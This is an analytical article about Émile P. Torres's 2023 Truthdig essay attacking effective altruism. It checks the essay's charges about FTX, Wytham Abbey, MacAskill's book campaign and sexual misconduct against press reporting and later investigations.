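# Émile P. Torres's 2023 Truthdig essay against effective altruism

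## The essay, its author and the movement it attacks

*Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies* is a Truthdig essay by the American philosopher Émile P. Torres about the effective altruism movement. The Center for Genetics and Society, which reposted the opening, dates it to 9 November 2023. Days earlier, a New York jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud. He had founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of the movement's biggest donors. Torres reviews about eighteen months of bad news about the movement, including the fraud, an old racist email and a plan for a doomsday bunker, and argues that these things are connected. The essay's web address contains a longer title, in which effective altruism "is a welter of" the four items in the headline.

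### What effective altruists believe

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on the results. Its usual starting point is an argument that the philosopher Peter Singer made in the early 1970s. Most people would ruin a good suit to pull a drowning child out of a pond, he argued, so they should also be willing to give up the price of the suit to save a child on another continent. In the 2000s a group of Oxford philosophers, including William MacAskill and Toby Ord, began asking which charities do the most good with the money they receive. In *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), a Current Affairs interview with the magazine's editor, Nathan J. Robinson, Torres calls this a good question to investigate.

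Torres traces the trouble to earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. MacAskill argues that if you refuse a job at an objectionable company, somebody else will take it and probably won't give the salary away, so accepting it does more good. He rules out the very worst jobs, such as concentration camp guard. Torres replies in the Current Affairs interview that this exception has no good justification, because the replacement argument applies equally to the camp and the petrochemical firm. MacAskill pitched earning to give to Bankman-Fried over lunch in 2012.

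Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Much of its appeal comes from the number of people who could live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that 10^38 people could live in our local supercluster of galaxies, and later put the possible total at around 10^58, counting digital people in computer simulations. About 8 billion people are alive now. Longtermists who compare actions by expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability) can therefore assign a very large value to an action with a very small chance of success.

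In Truthdig's *Giving Altruism a Bad Name*, Torres compares two actions. The first has a probability of 10^-16 of adding one unit of happiness to each of 10^18 future people, which gives an expected value of 100. The second has a 50% chance of adding 100 units to one hungry person today, which gives an expected value of 50. Anyone who simply maximises expected value would pick the first. Torres grants that many effective altruists have not adopted longtermism, and that some longtermists still donate to fight poverty.

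### From insider to critic

Torres, who uses they/them pronouns, grew up in a fundamentalist evangelical family in Maryland and traces their interest in the end of the world to that upbringing. *Émile Torres* (2026), their author page at The Nation, credits them with four books and lists their research topics as eschatology, human extinction and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Torres wrote earlier work as Phil Torres, so several replies to them have that name in the title.

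For roughly the first decade of their career, Torres called themselves an effective altruist, a longtermist and a transhumanist, meaning someone who wants to use technology to radically enhance human beings. They broke with the movement around 2019. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) recalls a colleague at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announcing that year that "Effective Altruism is the devil". Torres strongly disagreed at first, but a few months later was "basically on board".

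In 2023 Andrew Anthony of The Observer called Torres longtermism's "most vehement critic". Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined TESCREAL, an acronym that groups EA and longtermism with five related outlooks. By November 2026 Torres was looking for money to found an "anti-TESCREAL institute" (Torres 2026, *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*).

The essay argues from the movement's conduct to its ideas, but Torres would reject much of the movement's philosophy, including longtermism, even if FTX had never collapsed. In the Current Affairs interview, Torres argues that nobody has any idea what the world will look like in a million years, so we should work on problems we understand, such as poverty and climate change. Many longtermists think the absence of vast numbers of happy future people would be a catastrophe in its own right. Torres finds this "very implausible"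 and holds that extinction without violence, say through falling birth rates, would not be bad in itself, though they do not wish for it.

### The 2023 Truthdig series

The November essay followed several other articles Torres published in 2023. According to Truthdig's *TD Original* page, Torres's series for the site, "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century: New Names, Old Ideas", began on 20 January, shortly after Bostrom's old email became public. By May, Torres had also written about Bostrom, longtermism's links to eugenics and the history of selective breeding. In June, Torres turned to TESCREAL and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

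"Giving Altruism a Bad Name", from 30 March, belongs to the same series and attacks the part of EA that most outsiders admire. Torres discusses Anthony Kalulu, a Ugandan farmer who argues that the movement's charity ratings shut out organisations run by poor people. The evaluator GiveWell could estimate the cost of saving a child's life with bed nets at $3,340, but nobody could produce such a figure for the crop-processing plant Kalulu wants to build. Torres objects that judging charities by this measure settles the matter in advance and leaves the decision with donors in rich countries, but does not show that the plant would do more good than the nets.

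Almost none of this reappears in the November essay, which criticizes how people in the movement behave and does not address whether EA's charities work.

### The charges

Most of the essay compiles other people's reporting, mainly from Time, The New Yorker, Vox, the Financial Times and Quartz. Torres adds their own material, having drawn public attention to a country-house purchase, found Bostrom's email, heard from an informant in public relations and received threats.

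| Charge | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| EA leaders took Bankman-Fried's money although he had likened parts of crypto to Ponzi schemes | His own remarks in 2022, on the Odd Lots podcast and to the Financial Times |
| MacAskill heard repeated warnings about Bankman-Fried | Unnamed sources in Time |
| Earning to give led Bankman-Fried into crypto, and so to the FTX fraud | Court verdict on seven counts; a 2022 press profile |
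| Effective Ventures, the legal body that housed several EA organisations, bought Wytham Abbey near Oxford and kept most members in the dark | Torres's own discovery; a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site; The New Yorker |
| Leading figures spent lavishly, on a book party at a $438-a-head restaurant and on jets and Bahamian property | Press reports |
| MacAskill had up to $10 million to promote a book while advertising his own modest living | Anonymous informant at a PR firm |
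| Leaders passed on a false story about Bankman-Fried's humble life | The New Yorker, partly from an unnamed senior member |
| Bostrom wrote a racist email in 1996, and his apology did not withdraw its claim about race and intelligence | The email; Bostrom's published apology |
| The Centre for Effective Altruism tested PELTIV, a secret score for people that took IQ into account | Leaked document, which Carla Cremer described in Vox |
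| The movement ostracises its critics | Anonymous forum post by about ten members; Torres's own experience, including threats |
| The movement resembles an apocalyptic cult | An unnamed former insider; a comment by Sarah Taber, who grew up in a cult |
| The movement tolerates sexual harassment and abuse | Women whom Charlotte Alter interviewed for Time |
| FTX's charitable arm discussed buying the island nation of Nauru and building a bunker there for effective altruists | Memo in a court filing, which Quartz reported |

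The essay's evidence is very uneven. Anyone can look up a verdict or a court filing, but readers have to take Torres's word for the PR informant and the threatening messages. Torres also attributes the whole movement's funding to Bankman-Fried, writing that EA leaders were happy to take his money and putting it at "an estimated $46 billion in committed funding". Six months earlier, in the Current Affairs interview, Torres had given $46.1 billion as the committed funding of the entire movement.

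The "eighteen months" describe when the news came out. Bostrom wrote the email in 1996, Cremer received the PELTIV document in 2019, and the warnings about Bankman-Fried go back to the first months of his trading firm, Alameda. Problems that go back years look less like a run of bad luck, which supports Torres's argument. But FTX's collapse also drew scrutiny to the movement, and scrutiny can expose decades of unrelated embarrassments within a few months.

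### From scandals to a worldview

Torres's central inference, stated near the start of the Truthdig essay, is that the incidents are "not one-off controversies" but "evince a pattern of behaviors and proclivities". Torres argues that this pattern should worry reasonable people because the EA worldview is now everywhere in Silicon Valley, drives the race to build AGI and has begun to reach the UK government and the United Nations.

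The spread of a worldview is alarming on these grounds only if the worldview produces the behaviour, a premise Torres leaves unstated. Torres supplies a mechanism later, in the passage about Wytham Abbey, arguing that when ethics becomes a branch of economics, people can justify nearly any expense by adjusting the inputs. In Torres's example, there is a small chance that a young visitor to the house takes up earning to give, becomes the first trillionaire and donates 99 percent of the fortune to the movement. Torres doesn't specify the probability, but with a $990 billion donation, the $18.5 million purchase breaks even if the chance is about one in 53,500, which no one could confidently rule out.

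This is a good objection to that style of calculation, but a weaker account of what anyone was thinking. Torres writes that such reasoning is "presumably" why MacAskill held the expensive book party. Torres also calls it "likely" that the reasoning was behind Bankman-Fried's spending on jets and mansions, though rich people with no interest in moral philosophy buy them too.

The inference combines three claims: that the events happened, that the movement's leaders are to blame for them, and that its ideas caused them. Proving one does not prove the others. The verdict establishes that Bankman-Fried committed fraud, but not what MacAskill knew. If MacAskill did ignore warnings, the cause could be expected-value reasoning or the ordinary reluctance of any charity to question a generous donor.

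Torres most plainly conflates blame with causation when they write that without the 2012 lunch Bankman-Fried "probably wouldn't be in prison today". That may well be true, but it is equally true of his first job in finance, which the Wall Street trading firm Jane Street gave him. Nobody thinks that hiring him makes Jane Street responsible for FTX.

The claim about ideas is strongest when applied to the story of Bankman-Fried's humble life. A person who judges acts by their total consequences has a reason to keep quiet about a donor's penthouse if doing so brings in money for good causes, and The New Yorker reported that people in the movement widely knew how he lived. Defenders can answer that the official doctrine forbids this, since MacAskill has endorsed a definition on which effective altruists do the most good they can "without violating constraints". Torres replies that leaders professed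 their attachment to common-sense morality only after FTX had failed, and that they had raised no objection when Bankman-Fried talked about Ponzi schemes.

The same mechanism explains little about some of the other charges. Bostrom wrote the email fifteen years before effective altruism had a name, so the movement's reasoning can't have produced it. Torres explains that case differently, arguing that eugenic attitudes were part of longtermism from the start. On harassment, Torres quotes a passage from Time that blames a heavily male membership, the mixing of professional and private lives, polyamory and an overlap with "tech-bro dominated" groups. A social scene could have all of these features without anyone in it ever calculating an expected value. So even if every charge were true, the problems would have several causes, but Torres's argument for worrying about the worldview requires most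 of them to result from it.

### Replies

No prominent point-by-point reply to the November essay seems to exist. Most published rebuttals of Torres respond to other texts. In *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Haydn Belfield responds to an earlier short book. He concedes that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argues that newer versions of longtermism, above all Ord's, do not face the same problems. In an open letter on the EA Forum about an article Torres wrote for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a writer who signs only as John demands an apology and the retraction of an allegation of research misconduct. The first commenter sympathised with John but downvoted the letter, wanting to see less of this material on the forum. If that attitude is common, it would partly explain the apparent lack of a detailed reply to the November essay.

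Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* is the reply that bears most directly on the essay's inference. It objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the TESCREAL beliefs as though they held them all, when an effective altruist may well worry about advanced AI and reject transhumanism. If people can hold one of these beliefs without the others, a charge against Bostrom's views on intelligence does not apply to someone who buys bed nets, and Torres has to say which idea caused which scandal.

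Twenty days after the essay appeared, Pablo (2023) shared *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, a general defence of the movement by the blogger Scott Alexander, on the EA Forum. An early commenter, elifland, agreed that EA had done some really good things but did not think the piece showed that the movement's overall effect on the world was positive. A list of good works doesn't answer Torres's argument, since a movement can save many lives and still have leaders who cover for a fraudulent donor.

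## Bankman-Fried, Wytham Abbey and the book campaign

Whether the movement's leaders covered for Bankman-Fried depends on what they had heard about him and when. Torres first discusses Bankman-Fried's public remarks from the spring of 2022, then the warnings that people gave the leaders in private.

### The Ponzi remarks

According to Torres, Bankman-Fried said on the Odd Lots podcast in April 2022 that decentralised finance is basically "one of the largest Ponzi schemes in history". He did not use those words in the exchange. In the episode, *Sam Bankman-Fried and Matt Levine on How to Make Money in Crypto*, Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, asked him to explain yield farming, in which traders deposit cryptocurrency with an online service that rewards them with its own newly made tokens.

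Bankman-Fried asked his listeners to imagine a box that does nothing. People put money in it, and every day its makers give the depositors tokens. The tokens should be worth almost nothing, but suppose the market values the whole supply at $20 million. If the box holds $100 million and depositors collect $16 million of tokens a year, they earn 16 percent, which attracts more deposits. Those deposits make the box look valuable, which raises the token's price and therefore the return. "And then everyone makes money," he finished.

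Levine said that Bankman-Fried sounded like a man in "the Ponzi business". Bankman-Fried called that a "pretty reasonable response", then argued that the biggest of these services had real products behind them and that many start-ups also burn investors' money to look big. The word "Ponzi" was Levine's, and it referred to yield farming, only one part of decentralised finance.

The correction doesn't help the movement's leaders much. Bankman-Fried had accepted the comparison, guessed that traders made about $5 billion a year from yield farming, and told the Financial Times a month later that crypto had more Ponzi schemes "kinda per capita" than other fields. The podcast wasn't obscure either, since Bloomberg ran a separate article on the exchange, *Sam Bankman-Fried Described Yield Farming and Left Matt Levine Stunned*. But Torres offers no evidence about which leaders heard either remark,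 and describing a Ponzi scheme is not the same as running one. Some people may have found his candour reassuring.

Torres's figure of $46 billion is actually for the whole movement, and it also exaggerates what the leaders stood to gain from Bankman-Fried. The FTX Future Fund, his main vehicle for longtermist grants, gave away a little over $160 million in under nine months, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. That is about 1/290 of Torres's figure, though still enough to make a charity reluctant to ask questions. The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* quotes Carla Cremer, who was already complaining in August 2022 that people in the movement deferred to Bankman-Fried on public policy because he was good at crypto.

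### What the leaders had heard

The private warnings are much more damaging. Torres understates the evidence for them, quoting one sentence from TIME's March 2023 investigation that is attributed only to "sources". TIME interviewed seven people, quoted a former Alameda engineer, Naia Bouscal, by name, and read a 2018 planning document and emails between senior figures.

In April 2018 four Alameda executives confronted Bankman-Fried in the firm's Berkeley office. In their planning document they accused him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results. They offered to buy him out, but he refused, and they resigned along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. One of the four was Tara Mac Aulay, Alameda's co-founder and a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

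Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, and to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the movement. One senior figure wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Bouscal, who was with Mac Aulay just after she spoke to him in late 2018, said that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side".

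There are reasons to discount some of this. Bouscal is a close friend and former partner of Mac Aulay, and some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of old quarrels at the Centre. More importantly, nobody told TIME that they warned of a specific crime, and prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, after these people had left. An early Alameda employee similarly argues in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that those who quit before FTX existed could not have had first-hand knowledge of its dealings with Alameda.

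The complaints about Bankman-Fried in 2018 look a lot like what came out in 2022. Bouscal recalled that he did not separate Alameda's own money from its trading capital, and that "it was all one pool". The US securities regulator later alleged that there was no meaningful distinction between FTX customers' funds and Alameda's. Nobody could have deduced the fraud from the warnings, but they were a good reason not to vouch for him. Yet when Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked "You vouch for him?" and MacAskill answered "Very much so!" This exchange, which became public in a lawsuit, is probably the strongest piece of evidence against MacAskill, and Torres's essay leaves it out.

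Torres also omits a later warning. In July 2022, four months before FTX collapsed, someone wrote in a private Slack group of senior effective altruists that Bankman-Fried had a reputation in some circles as "someone who regularly breaks laws to make money", Gideon Lewis-Kraus reported in The New Yorker that December. The person who posted this presented it mainly as a public-relations risk and had no evidence of a particular offence, but did raise the subject of crime, which the 2018 warnings apparently had not.

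Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported that MacAskill tweeted after the collapse that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' funds then "he betrayed me". MacAskill declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because Effective Ventures had commissioned an independent investigation in December 2022. The law firm Mintz carried it out and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. That clears them of complicity but leaves the more awkward question of why they had trusted him after 2018.

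Effective Ventures paid $26.8 million back to the FTX bankruptcy estate. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, closed its inquiry into the charity in May 2024. According to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026), the commission found weaknesses in the charity's governance but said that the trustees had tried to fix them at the earliest opportunity. A judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in March 2024, and he appealed.

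Lewis-Kraus concluded that the leaders had behaved "more or less normally", since professional investors had made the same mistake, but that they thought of themselves as exceptional. This verdict is awkward for both sides. If venture capitalists with no interest in moral philosophy also failed to look closely at Bankman-Fried, effective altruist ideas are not needed to explain the failure. But the movement promoted itself as better than other people at judging evidence, and its leaders had been given evidence about Bankman-Fried directly.

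### Did earning to give cause the fraud?

Torres rests this charge on MacAskill's lunch with Bankman-Fried, which TIME dates to 2013 rather than 2012. The founding of Alameda is better evidence for it. Bankman-Fried and Mac Aulay planned to donate half of the company's profits to effective altruist causes. Two donors to the movement helped finance the company. Currency trader Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn lent $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether. TIME's sources thought that without such donors the firm would have needed months to raise anything close to this, and on worse terms. "Almost everyone who came on in those early days was an EA," Bouscal said. According to Prospect, Bankman-Fried pitched the firm to like-minded investors as a way to make a lot of money and do a lot of good, and how it would make the money was secondary.

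Bankman-Fried got his first capital, most of his first colleagues and his career plan from the effective altruism movement. Without it, Alameda, and therefore FTX, would probably not have existed. But the people who tried to remove him in 2018 came from the same movement, and many of them also planned to give away most of their salaries. They wanted proper accounts and honest reports to investors. Earning to give therefore cannot by itself explain why he committed fraud while they resigned.

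One possible explanation for the fraud is an unusually crude form of consequentialism. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda in its last years, testified at the trial that Bankman-Fried did not think rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted his utilitarian outlook. Her testimony supports Torres better than anything in the essay, because it connects an idea to Bankman-Fried's conduct. MacAskill disagreed when he finally discussed FTX at length, in podcast interviews in April 2024. He argued that the fraud did not look like the product of a careful calculation, and that white-collar criminals typically don't weigh up the consequences at all. Both could be right, because someone may reject the rule against stealing on principle and still drift into theft without calculating the consequences. In that case the philosophy removed a restraint, which is a lesser charge than Torres's but still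 a serious one.

### The Corolla and the penthouse

MacAskill told Lewis-Kraus the standard story about Bankman-Fried, who supposedly got around in a battered old Corolla, used a beanbag as a bed and shared his home with nine other people. He did not mention that the home was a $40 million penthouse in the Bahamas. The story had once been fairly accurate. Prospect reports that in Michael Lewis's biography, a former colleague at Jane Street recalled that the young Bankman-Fried "didn't have a lifestyle". By 2021 the company around him had a lavish one. *Behind the scenes of how ‘effective altruism’ went to die* (Chow, 2024) contrasts a philosophy of giving money away with a firm that seemed only to spend it.

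Torres concludes that leaders who knew about the penthouse were "basically, lying about his lifestyle by omission" because the lie was useful. The New Yorker's evidence does not establish this, because its unnamed source added that people had somehow left the contradictions unexamined. A billionaire's old Corolla makes a more memorable anecdote than his penthouse, so people could have passed the story on without any plan to deceive. But anyone who repeats it to a journalist as evidence of a donor's commitment has a duty to check that it is still true.

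### Why Effective Ventures bought a manor house

No FTX money went into Wytham Abbey, which Effective Ventures bought in April 2022 for just under £15 million. Open Philanthropy recommended £17.3 million in grants to buy the house, renovate it and run it as a conference venue.

Torres writes that the leadership answered the outcry by insisting that the house would be worth the money if it attracted "the next Sam Bankman-Fried", but the leaders never gave that answer. The line is Lewis-Kraus's own gloss in his New Yorker profile of MacAskill, published in August 2022, about four months before the outcry. It concerns spending "thousands of dollars" on recruitment, which is enough for a retreat but not for a manor house. Torres is not alone in connecting the line to the house. Lewis-Kraus mentions the abbey just before it, and Oxford Clarion's *The life and death of Oxford’s ‘effective altruism’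 dream* quotes the passage in its own criticism of the house.

The profile also weakens the charge that the movement kept the purchase from its members. Effective Ventures had not announced it, but anyone who read The New Yorker could have learned of it. The forum member whom Torres quotes as "shocked, angry, and upset" admitted in the same post, *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey*, to skimming over the sentence in August. Well before Torres's essay appeared, the member added a note, which Torres does not quote, saying they had judged prematurely and no longer had a strong opinion.

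Owen Cotton-Barratt, the Effective Ventures trustee who conceived the project, said he had been impressed by specialist venues such as Oberwolfach, a German mathematics institute where researchers can discuss ideas without having to organise anything, and wanted something similar near Oxford. He visited three houses with at least 20 bedrooms, including Wytham Abbey. The other two would have cost about £6 million and £9 million but needed building work that he expected to cost millions and take years. Wytham was larger and had several rooms that could hold more than 40 people. He expected the outcome of buying it to fall somewhere between saving some money and costing a little more than renting venues.

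The funder's reasoning was closer to what Torres describes. Claire Zabel, who assessed the grant for Open Philanthropy, explained on the forum that her team asks how many promising people a grant will lead into longtermist careers per dollar. Her team had surveyed about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work and found that many said in-person events had strongly influenced them. Recruitment was therefore part of the case for the abbey, although Zabel was thinking of future researchers rather than billionaires.

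Zabel was also a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity whose grant of more than £10 million she was assessing. A commenter with 12 years' experience in charities was "astounded". Another replied that Zabel had nothing personal to gain and was in effect Open Philanthropy's representative on the board. Torres does not mention this conflict of interest, though it is a more concrete complaint about how the movement handled money than the building's age and splendour.

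### The trillionaire and the resale price

In Torres's trillionaire example, the house pays for itself if the chance of such a donor is about one in 53,500. If 10,000 people visit the house over the years, each needs only a one in 535 million chance of becoming the donor. No survey could distinguish that chance from one ten times larger or smaller, yet the difference determines whether the house is a bargain or a waste of money.

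A careful user of expected value would object that the calculation leaves out the alternatives. The future trillionaire might just as well have visited the £6 million house, so only the extra £9 million needs justifying. This is a fair correction, but the answer still depends on how much a grander house raises the odds of inspiring the visitor, and somebody has to make up that number.

Nobody seems to have defended the purchase this way. In *Is Wytham Abbey really a bad purchase*, forum members argued about rental yields and resale. One objected that a yield of 2.4 percent was terrible for property, and that £15 million invested at 8 percent could pay for 50 days of rented venues a year and still grow several times over in 23 years. *Reflections on Wytham Abbey*, whose author's organisation sponsored a similar venue near Prague, defended the purchase on the grounds that longtermists had a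 lot of money and very little time. A critic replied that the same argument would have applied equally to a purchase of £150,000 or £150 million. Someone answered that £150 million for an equivalent house would have been a rip-off, which is true, but it only shows that Effective Ventures paid the going rate.

Much of the defence depended on getting the money back. Zabel's team treated the cost as "somewhere in the low millions", because Effective Ventures could resell the house, and thought it unlikely that Effective Ventures would lose most of the investment. A commenter on *Reflections on Wytham Abbey* expected Effective Ventures to recover at least half of the price "even in the very worst market conditions". Another forum member forecast a loss of $1 million to $3 million.

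Effective Ventures completed the sale in November 2025 for £5.95 million, roughly the price of the cheapest house Cotton-Barratt had rejected. It lost about £9 million, or 60 percent of what it had paid, and chose not to wait in the hope that the market for country estates would recover. One of the forum's critics put the cost of saving a life at $5,000, and at that rate the lost money could have saved more than two thousand lives. The funder probably would not have spent it on bed nets, but effective altruists themselves popularized this kind of comparison.

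Torres was right that someone can make a purchase look reasonable by choosing the inputs, but identified the wrong one. The optimistic number was the resale value, which reduced the expected net cost of a £15 million house to a few million pounds. Unlike the odds of meeting a trillionaire, the resale forecast could be checked, and it proved wrong.

Open Philanthropy had reserved the right to ask for a sale if the venue proved poor value. It asked for one after FTX's collapse had reduced the money available and raised Open Philanthropy's standards for new grants. The official who reviewed the project said that bad publicity was among the ten most important considerations but not the top three. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote that he should have objected at the start but had failed to foresee that an "effective altruist castle" would become a symbol of hypocrisy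 and hurt people who had nothing to do with it.

### The book budget

According to Torres's anonymous informant, the only source on the campaign for *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill paid one public-relations firm $12,000 a month and "had floated a budget ceiling of $10 million", much of it from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By September 2026 Torres was writing that MacAskill had received a budget of that size, but gave no new evidence that he had received the money rather than only mentioned the figure to a contractor.

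MacAskill does not seem to have replied publicly on this point, and there seems to be no published figure for what the campaign cost. The only specific payment in the story is the firm's retainer of $12,000 a month, which $10 million would have covered for 69 years. MacAskill apparently hired other firms too, and advertising is expensive, but Torres's informant said that the firm had no idea how to spend so much.

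Torres thinks MacAskill was duplicitous to tell television audiences that he gives away more than half of his income while he had access to millions for promotion. But both can be true, because a donor's money for publicising a book is not the author's income. Viewers might still have liked to know how much money was behind the interview. Torres also says that the book succeeded "because of money rather than merit". Nobody could establish that without knowing both what MacAskill spent and how the book would have sold otherwise.

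MacAskill may not have paid for the launch dinner. His emailed invitation, which TIME quotes, described the event as "hosted by my friend, Sam Bankman-Fried". This makes the dinner weaker evidence of how MacAskill spent money, but stronger evidence of how close he was to Bankman-Fried, whom several people had warned him about.

### The Nauru memo

Bankman-Fried's brother Gabriel and an FTX Foundation official wrote the Nauru memo, which Quartz reported in July 2023, drawing on FTX's bankruptcy case in Delaware. They proposed the shelter to "ensure that most EAs survive" an event in which between 50 and 99.99 percent of people die.

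Torres calls this a plan that FTX hatched. The filing shows that two people wrote the idea down, not that anyone approached Nauru or set money aside. The memo is weak evidence about the wider movement. But one of the two people worked for the foundation that was funding much of the movement's work on existential risk, and the memo gives effective altruists priority in a catastrophe that the movement says it wants to prevent for everybody.

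## Sexual misconduct, treatment of critics and whether the cases are typical

Torres turns from a few leaders' handling of money to sexual misconduct in the wider movement, drawing on an article by Charlotte Alter published in TIME in February 2023. Seven women connected to effective altruism told Alter about misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Alter interviewed more than 30 people in and around the movement and checked the women's accounts against documents and with people they had told soon afterwards.

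Torres misquotes the article in one important place. The essay says Alter "reported" the passage blaming the movement's maleness and polyamory, but Alter's sentence begins with "They say that", referring to the women. The essay therefore presents the women's opinion about the cause as the journalist's finding.

### How close the cases were to the movement

Some of the accused men had much closer ties to effective altruist organisations than others. One had held significant roles at two of them. Another helped run a shared house in San Francisco. The house had no formal link to the movement, but about a third of its residents were effective altruists and it hosted effective altruist events.

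Two women accused the man at the house of sexual misconduct, which he denies. The residents debated what to do in a shared document. One wrote that if 1 to 10 percent of people have committed sexual assault, there was "a probability between 27% and 96%" of living with someone who had done something horrible. These figures are correct for a household of about 31 people, since 1 − 0.99^31 is 27 percent and 1 − 0.9^31 is 96 percent. But they apply to 31 strangers with no complaints against them, and the residents had two complaints about one man. This is the best evidence in the article for Torres's view that the movement's ideas affect its conduct, because a fondness for probabilities made a specific accusation look unremarkable. However, the example comes from only one house, and TIME does not say whether the resident who did the calculation was an effective altruist.

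Julia Wise, who handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told TIME that she had received roughly 20 a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She doubted that the movement was to blame, since sexual misconduct happens everywhere and some of the accused had barely taken part in effective altruism.

A woman told TIME that an "influential figure in EA" arranged her flight to Britain for a job interview, had her stay at his home and made an explicit sexual remark when she arrived. Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues, in *EV UK board statement on Owen’s resignation*, identified him as Owen Cotton-Barratt, the Effective Ventures trustee behind Wytham Abbey. He resigned on 11 February 2023. The woman had reported him in 2021, when he was already on the board, to Wise, who was a friend of his. Wise informed the full boards of the British and American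 charities only after the article came out. When a forum user asked whether anyone would have investigated him without the article, Wise said she hoped she would have seen that there was more to do, but "it's possible I wouldn't have recognized this".

The two boards hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills and announced their conclusions in January 2024, in Effective Ventures' *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*. They found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger and less influential women, sometimes after Wise had told him such behaviour was inappropriate, and banned him from the charities' activities for two years. They also found that Wise's team had made "important mistakes" and had no clear rules on conflicts of interest or on when to alert the boards, but they disciplined no one on the team. Cotton-Barratt said one finding,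 about unwanted contact, confused him, but he accepted the restrictions and called the overall impression "broadly accurate".

Four months later the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) described the matter as an "isolated serious incident" and reported no wider problem of the kind within the charity. The charity's own boards had just called the conduct repeated, so "isolated" makes sense only if the commission meant that nobody else there had behaved in the same way.

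### Whether anything changed

Torres wrote in November 2023 that it was "not clear that anything significant has changed" since the TIME article. By early 2024, however, the boards had ordered Wise's team to write formal policies, which the charities' lawyers had to approve. Wise said that caseworkers now reviewed difficult cases together, and that in one recent case, two of them had written separate proposals before comparing them.

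The Centre for Effective Altruism later mishandled another case. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, Fran (2026) reports that in November 2024 a colleague circulated a document that included a sexualised account of a rape she had suffered outside work. The chief executive was among the recipients, and for about nine months senior managers did nothing to protect Fran. After she complained, an outside lawyer concluded that the document was harassment. The Centre still expected her to work in the same office as its author, and suggested separate walking paths and meal times. She resigned and appealed. A second investigator found that the document was sexual harassment under British law and that the Centre had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

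The colleague then left, the Centre paid her a settlement without asking for confidentiality, and the chief executive apologised publicly. The second investigator saw no evidence that managers had recognised the harassment and ignored it. That makes it negligence rather than a cover-up, but people with authority had again had the relevant information and did not act on it. As Fran understood it, the team that was supposed to have learned from the Cotton-Barratt case offered to help, but the Centre told it to leave the matter to human resources. Torres's doubt about reform looks better founded in 2026 than it did in 2023.

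In October 2026 the same writer and two colleagues began collecting reports of other incidents, hoping to persuade funders to impose minimum standards on the organisations they support. Lorenz (2026) says in *Discrimination in AI safety* that the three had heard many first-hand accounts of ineffective or nonexistent reporting systems. Because the appeal asks for bad experiences, the responses can show what goes wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

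### Critics and threats

In January 2023 about ten effective altruists anonymously posted "Doing EA Better", a long critique of the movement, on its forum. They explained, in a passage Torres quotes, that speaking out posed a "significant risk" to their careers, their access to the movement's spaces and their chances of ever getting funding again. Forum members upvoted the post and argued about it at length. The authors feared employers and funders rather than commenters, so this reception doesn't show that they were wrong to hide their names.

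Many of the women who spoke to TIME gave a similar reason for staying anonymous, saying that a few people and organisations control the good jobs. Two groups with quite different complaints therefore had the same fear, which is good evidence that the fear was real but not that retaliation was common.

Torres says they were no longer welcome once they began to criticise the movement, and received threats when they did so regularly. Torres reports that anonymous accounts twice sent messages such as "better be careful or an EA superhero will break your kneecaps", and that an email in June 2023 alluded to a short film about a murder-suicide. Torres attributes the threats to "the EA community" but does not explain how they know who sent them.

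### Is it a cult?

Torres bases the charge that effective altruism is a "cult" mainly on the PELTIV scores, the suppression of criticism and the belief that AI may soon kill everyone. Torres repeated the charge at length in a December 2025 essay, *Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult — Here's Why*, and was still calling the movement "a dangerous cult" in September 2026.

The belief about AI is a weak reason to use the word, because it is a forecast whose truth doesn't depend on how the people who hold it behave. Secretly scoring people is creepy, but sales teams and recruiters do it too. Suppression of criticism would be much better evidence, but the record on that is mixed. Fran wrote a post on the movement's own forum accusing the Centre's leadership of cowardice, and it reached a score of +683. When the chief executive replied with an apology, commenters criticized it in detail. But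 the colleague at the Centre who had told Fran about the document was afraid of getting into trouble for it.

Other common features of a cult are missing. The movement has no membership list, and anyone can call themselves an effective altruist. MacAskill, its best-known leader, largely disappeared from public view for six months after FTX collapsed, and the movement carried on without him. Fran resigned from her job but still likes effective altruism, and she gave part of her settlement to charities that GiveWell recommends.

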